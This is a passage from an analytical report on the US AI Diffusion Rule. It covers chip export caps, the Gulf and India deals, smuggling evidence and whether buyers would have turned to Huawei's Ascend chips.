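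Private projects were larger still. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission* cited a one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, planned with Nvidia in Gujarat. In a later project, Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, plans to install about 27,000 GPUs with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, as Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*. At that ratio, a gigawatt would power about 320,000 GPUs. Reliance could not have built its data centre under the country cap. To make much progress on it, the company would have needed validated status and an arrangement between Delhi and Washington.

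The participants in the April meeting did not reject the rule's aims. Chaudhuri and Mohanty described the case for stopping chip trafficking as sound, but found general agreement that the rule needed revision. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump had agreed in February to speed up the building of American AI infrastructure in India, and the rule's limits worked against that. The meeting's main proposal was to set caps according to a country's friendliness to the United States, use of AI and population, the last of which would have favored India.

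### The Gulf agreements

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had less status to lose, because their buyers needed American licences before the rule. Their difficulty was the cap, and Microsoft and Amazon made most of the public case against it.

In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The centre of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi-backed company G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American firms. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the United States also reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The rule's ordinary cap would have allowed about 13,000 of the GB300 chips that Stargate UAE is to use.

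In November 2025, the Commerce Department issued the first large authorisation, approving exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Even if the companies had to share that number equally, each country would receive more from this one authorisation than its cap would have allowed over three years.

| Date | Buyer | Volume | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips | Preliminary agreement, later finalised |
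| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | American authorisation |
| November 2025 | Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Company's purchase plan |
| August 2026 | Humain | AMD MI355X systems | In operation |
| October 2026 | Humain | About 27,000 Nvidia GPUs | First phase due from late 2026 |

In July 2026 the UAE obtained better terms. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, allows the UAE government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies operating there can do the same: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE, including state-owned corporations, still needs a licence or individual approval. BIS did not cap the number of chips.

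The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By then they must become American companies or apply again. BIS also kept its separate controls on end uses and end users, so approved companies still face limits on how they use the chips and who they pass them to. Freifeld reported that earlier licences for G42 had been contentious within the government, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the July rule on similar grounds, and because a member of the UAE's royal family behind G42 had bought 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company.

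Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment, and its buyers still need licences. Humain's latest expansion, announced with Nvidia in October 2026, is 84 megawatts, and 50 of those are for an unnamed American customer rather than Saudi users, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Deliveries are harder to confirm than announcements. The clearest evidence is TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), which reported in August 2026 that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers. The Nvidia figures mostly describe what the Gulf companies may buy or plan to buy and do not show how many chips have arrived. Larger Saudi deployments are due to begin in mid-2027. Hancock reported in November 2026 that Gulf governments feared slower American approvals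 after the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, strengthened calls in Congress for tighter chip controls.

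## The security case for the rule, and whether buyers would have turned to China

Supporters of the rule wanted to stop third countries from passing chips to China, keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries, and make foreign governments accept security terms in exchange for chips. Most also wanted changes to the text. Critics answered that the rule would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. Whether that would have happened depended largely on how many chips China could spare.

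### Diversion through third countries

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, sent BIS its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 29 April 2025. It wanted a worldwide licence requirement because Chinese buyers were setting up shell companies in third countries faster than American agencies could respond. It also opposed pausing the rule while the government revised it, since Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline.

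The results of earlier regional controls supported the case for worldwide coverage. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS restricted sales to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion, and that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. It predicts that new controls there would shift smuggling again, perhaps to India or Latin America. BIS nevertheless returned to controls on individually named countries in November 2026.

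Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, was also concerned about Chinese developers using chips remotely. On the podcast ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, he favoured supervising data centre operators, who would regularly account for their chips and check what customers did with them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) shared this concern. Its *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) recommended either keeping the control on model weights, which CNAS thought limited training through the cloud, or making operators verify the identity of customers who rented very large amounts of computing power.

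Supporters agreed that the low-volume exception was too generous. Anthropic noted that BIS would not have reviewed an order of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. It asked for a lower limit but did not name one. The Carnegie Endowment suggested about 300 H100s per company, doubling each year for three years. That limit would have reached 2,400, more than the rule allowed, so the proposal was stricter only at first.

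### The smuggling cases and Nvidia's reply

Anthropic cited several smuggling cases, some of which are stronger evidence than others. One operation sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. The chips were worth $12 million in total, or about $226 each. An H100 cost roughly a hundred times as much, so these chips are very unlikely to have been the kind the Diffusion Rule covered.

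A more relevant case is in Singapore, where prosecutors said an alleged fraud over American servers involved $390 million. Anthropic described it as a scheme to supply DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, with Nvidia chips. At Anthropic's figure for the price of an H100, that sum would buy about 16,600 chips. To buy that many under the rule, the buyers would have needed licences, validated status or about ten unrelated companies that each ordered the maximum under the low-volume exception.

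An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American companies should focus on innovation rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling. The remark targeted two anecdotes in Anthropic's comment about individual couriers. One involved ordinary Intel PC processors, so the mockery was partly deserved. But Nvidia did not address the Singapore case or shell companies, which mattered far more to the argument for the rule.

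Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a larger but less settled case. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Singapore's police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, and none of this establishes that any chips reached China. Under the rule, a company buying on that scale would have needed BIS's approval whether or not it was diverting chips.

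None of these cases shows how many chips China obtained through third countries. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, told ChinaTalk that "no one really knows" what share of the chips going to tier two was diverted. Legal sales to China were large. Anthropic put Nvidia's 2024 shipments of the H20 to China at about one million. The Diffusion Rule did not restrict the H20, so even perfect enforcement would have left Chinese companies with many American chips, though not the best ones for training models.

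Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) observed in *Silent Saboteurs*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their model weights private, stood to gain from limits on foreign challengers. DeepSeek had just published a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 and charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, compared with OpenAI's $60. Anthropic also wrote that American developers could not get enough chips. They might get more if Nvidia sold fewer abroad.

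This interest does not make Anthropic's arguments wrong, but some of its evidence was weak. Anthropic cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI as a sign that export controls worked. Epoch estimated that since late 2021 the computing power used to train American models had grown fivefold a year, while that used for Chinese models had grown only threefold. BIS imposed its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, about a year after China's slower growth began, so the controls may have prolonged the gap but cannot have started it.

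### Keeping the largest data centres close

Anthropic compared data centres with chip factories. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent, and Goodrich blamed foreign governments that paid companies to build elsewhere. He expected the Gulf states to use their money in the same way. Anthropic warned that within three to five years the United States might depend on foreign data centres for its own computing. It thought companies could not build at full speed both at home and abroad, because chips and electrical equipment were scarce.

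Heim described the rule's location limits as an attempt to preserve the existing distribution of AI computing power. More than half of the world's total was already in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in tier one. The limits therefore placed little burden on most companies in 2025, but the shift Anthropic feared had also barely begun. The clearest sign of it was in Malaysia. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that data centre capacity there would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027.

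Goodrich argued that the country cap was still generous. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory's newest supercomputer, which models nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 GPUs, and the cap would have let every tier-two country build one that size. But commercial AI had already moved beyond that scale, and Elon Musk had recently announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

Other supporters wanted fewer limits. The Carnegie Endowment would have kept American cloud companies' overall limits but dropped the 7 per cent ceiling for each country, which it thought added little security. It also warned that restrictions on close allies would slow American companies, which needed electricity from countries such as Canada and Norway. CNAS wanted to keep something like the caps for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which it thought could overtake the United States, and to make it easy to export small quantities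 of chips everywhere else.

### Chips in exchange for commitments

Heim compared cloud computing to the banking system because the United States could give other countries access and later cut it off. Anthropic wanted to use this power before large data centres were built. Under its proposal, a country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement before it could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The country's government would align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop the country's companies from working with the Chinese military.

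Anthropic also proposed letting countries with strong controls move up a tier. The published rule gave them no way into tier one. The Carnegie Endowment wanted Washington to say openly that countries could move up, and would have put Poland, Israel and the whole EU in tier one from the start. Either change would have addressed Poland's complaint about its status.

Bargaining of this kind can fail if Washington asks for too much. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment warned that some governments might not value AI chips as highly as Silicon Valley did, and that the United States could then lose both the agreement and the market. They also doubted that officials could negotiate dozens of agreements at once. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and G42. The difficulty of negotiating so many separate agreements was an argument for a general rule with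 standard terms, even if the terms needed work.

### Think tanks that expected the rule to backfire

Harithas agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. He worried more about a slow drift away from American technology. He expected wealthy tier-two countries to use up their caps and keep buying from approved American companies, but also to start developing their own mid-range chips, such as chips for particular industrial tasks. He compared this with 2019, when American sanctions on Huawei and ZTE led China to start a national effort to become self-sufficient. He thought the rule would last only while complying cost less than switching, alternative chips stayed inefficient and China advanced more slowly than Washington expected.

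He also thought that, because the rule controlled only private weights, it would push countries towards published models, and some of the best of those came from Chinese companies. His forecast of drift is hard to test because he gave no date. His more specific prediction, that the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule, proved wrong within months.

Goujon and colleagues examined the assumptions behind the rule. One was that the United States could make other countries dependent on its technology before China had enough chips to offer an alternative. They thought the American lead was real but questioned how long it would last, since Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service chipmaking machines in China. Another assumption was that Chinese AI would stay mostly in China. DeepSeek undermined this assumption within a week of the rule's release by publishing a leading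 model that anyone could download.

Views differed even within CNAS. In April 2025 it endorsed the rule's security aims and said the rule could help preserve the American lead "despite its risks". Three months later, after the rule had been abandoned, Egan (2025) warned in the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security* that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival suppliers. She wanted to keep the most powerful clusters in the United States and its closest allies, and to promote exports of smaller ones.

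### The substitution argument, premise by premise

Glueck compared the threat from Chinese AI chips to Huawei's telecoms sales in Africa. The comparison holds only if buyers who reach the cap still want more chips, China has enough to export, Chinese chips and their software are good enough, and the customers stay with China afterwards.

Demand beyond the cap came mostly from a few countries. The Carnegie Endowment noted that most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips. A buyer who needed more could seek validated status, rent from an American cloud company or buy H20s. Goodrich expected governments that disliked the paperwork to choose the H20. The argument that buyers would have turned to China is strongest for Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Gulf states, whose plans were too large for the cap.

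The weakest premise of the argument that buyers would turn to China was that China could supply them. CSIS cited a projection by SemiAnalysis that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would have 14.3 million chips in the United States alone, and those would be more powerful. Goodrich said that Huawei was already struggling to fill orders from Baidu and Tencent at home. Huawei had been able to meet Africa's demand for telecoms equipment, but it had no similar surplus of AI chips.

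Huawei could still have supplied a few large projects. By Anthropic's figures, the 910C performs 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,480. Matching one country's cap would have taken about 63,000 of them, or 3.5 per cent of the projected output of 1.8 million chips. If all of those chips had been 910Cs, they would have matched the caps of about 28 countries, with none left for China. Goodrich thought China might export chips to a few prominent projects to make the American rule look like a failure.

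Production was also likely to grow. Goujon and colleagues cited a Financial Times report from early 2025 that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, had doubled the share of usable chips from its Ascend line in a year, from 20 to 40 per cent. Anthropic, however, wrote that the share for the 910B had stayed at 20 per cent from 2020 to 2025.

The lower quality of Huawei's chips would have mattered more to some buyers than to others. The 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, so a data centre using it would have needed about twice the electricity for the same work. Buyers could use more of the weaker chips, as Glueck had argued, and Anthropic itself acknowledged that Huawei's complete systems could match Nvidia's on paper. A Gulf state with cheap energy might have accepted the extra cost.

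Software was a harder problem for most buyers, because developers write AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA software and would have had to adapt them to Huawei's. Goodrich doubted that a new cloud company in Thailand could do that. Among about 260 AI systems whose hardware was public, Heim had found only two trained on Ascend chips.

Both sides expected early sales to have lasting effects, because changing supplier is expensive once a country has trained its engineers and built its applications on one company's products. The rule's designers hoped this would keep countries buying from American suppliers, while Glueck feared it would keep them buying from Huawei. Who was right depended on whether the caps began to hurt buyers before China had chips to sell. Heim said the rule was most likely to fail if officials assumed that China's weakness in 2025 would continue.

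### Chinese chips and models abroad since 2025

BIS never enforced the caps, so events since 2025 show what buyers did without them. Researchers can use those events to test whether China had chips to export, but not to determine how many customers the caps would have driven away.

When BIS released the rule, Goodrich knew of no large data centre outside China that ran on Chinese AI chips. Goujon and colleagues found in February 2025 that Huawei had been building data centres abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none had the hardware for AI. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported that Huawei's cloud business was still only considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America in June 2026.

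Supply still seems to be a large part of the reason. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) put Huawei's chip production at a fraction of the output of the United States and its partners, too little for Chinese developers to serve their models to users worldwide. Huawei says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). If so, Huawei's production has probably grown, but American restrictions also held back Nvidia's sales in China, and chips sold there are not available for export.

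American pressure makes the lack of foreign sales harder to interpret. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) read BIS's May 2025 guidance as prohibiting anyone, American or foreign, from using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D. Some buyers may have avoided Huawei for fear of penalties, and that deterrent would also have applied under the caps.

Chinese cloud companies expanded abroad, but often with American chips. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was a major customer of Oracle and Google for rented GPUs, according to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, and CSIS expected it to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Carnegie Endowment (2026) set out the case for allowing such rentals, which is that they earn money for American companies and let Washington see what Chinese companies are doing. The rule would have made this expansion harder, which supports its defenders' concern about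 Chinese access to chips abroad, but the expansion does not show that Huawei was ready to replace Nvidia.

Chinese models have spread much more easily than Chinese chips. Soon after DeepSeek published its R1 model, Nebius, a cloud company outside China, was offering it for $2.40 per million output tokens, close to DeepSeek's own price. DeepSeek itself had trouble serving the model, which Goujon and colleagues attributed to a shortage of computing power. Its developer service ran below full performance about 6 per cent of the time between late December 2024 and late February 2025. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* found that most national AI projects still depended heavily on American technology, though Chinese models offered an alternative to part of it. A country can therefore adopt a Chinese model and still buy Nvidia chips to run it.

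The best evidence that buyers would switch to Chinese chips comes from Malaysia. In September 2026 the government was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the chip was the Ascend 910C and that Malaysia had not announced a supplier or a quantity.

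If Malaysia picked Huawei chips for an AI project, it would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*. Huawei was also bidding to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, and American officials were working on a competing offer. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, would go on sale in 2027, the last year the caps would have covered.

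Malaysia was considering Huawei more than a year after Washington abandoned the caps, so the caps were not stopping it from buying Nvidia chips. It wanted to control its own data, which was reason enough to look at other suppliers. The rule may still have influenced Malaysia by showing every tier-two government that the United States was willing to ration chips.
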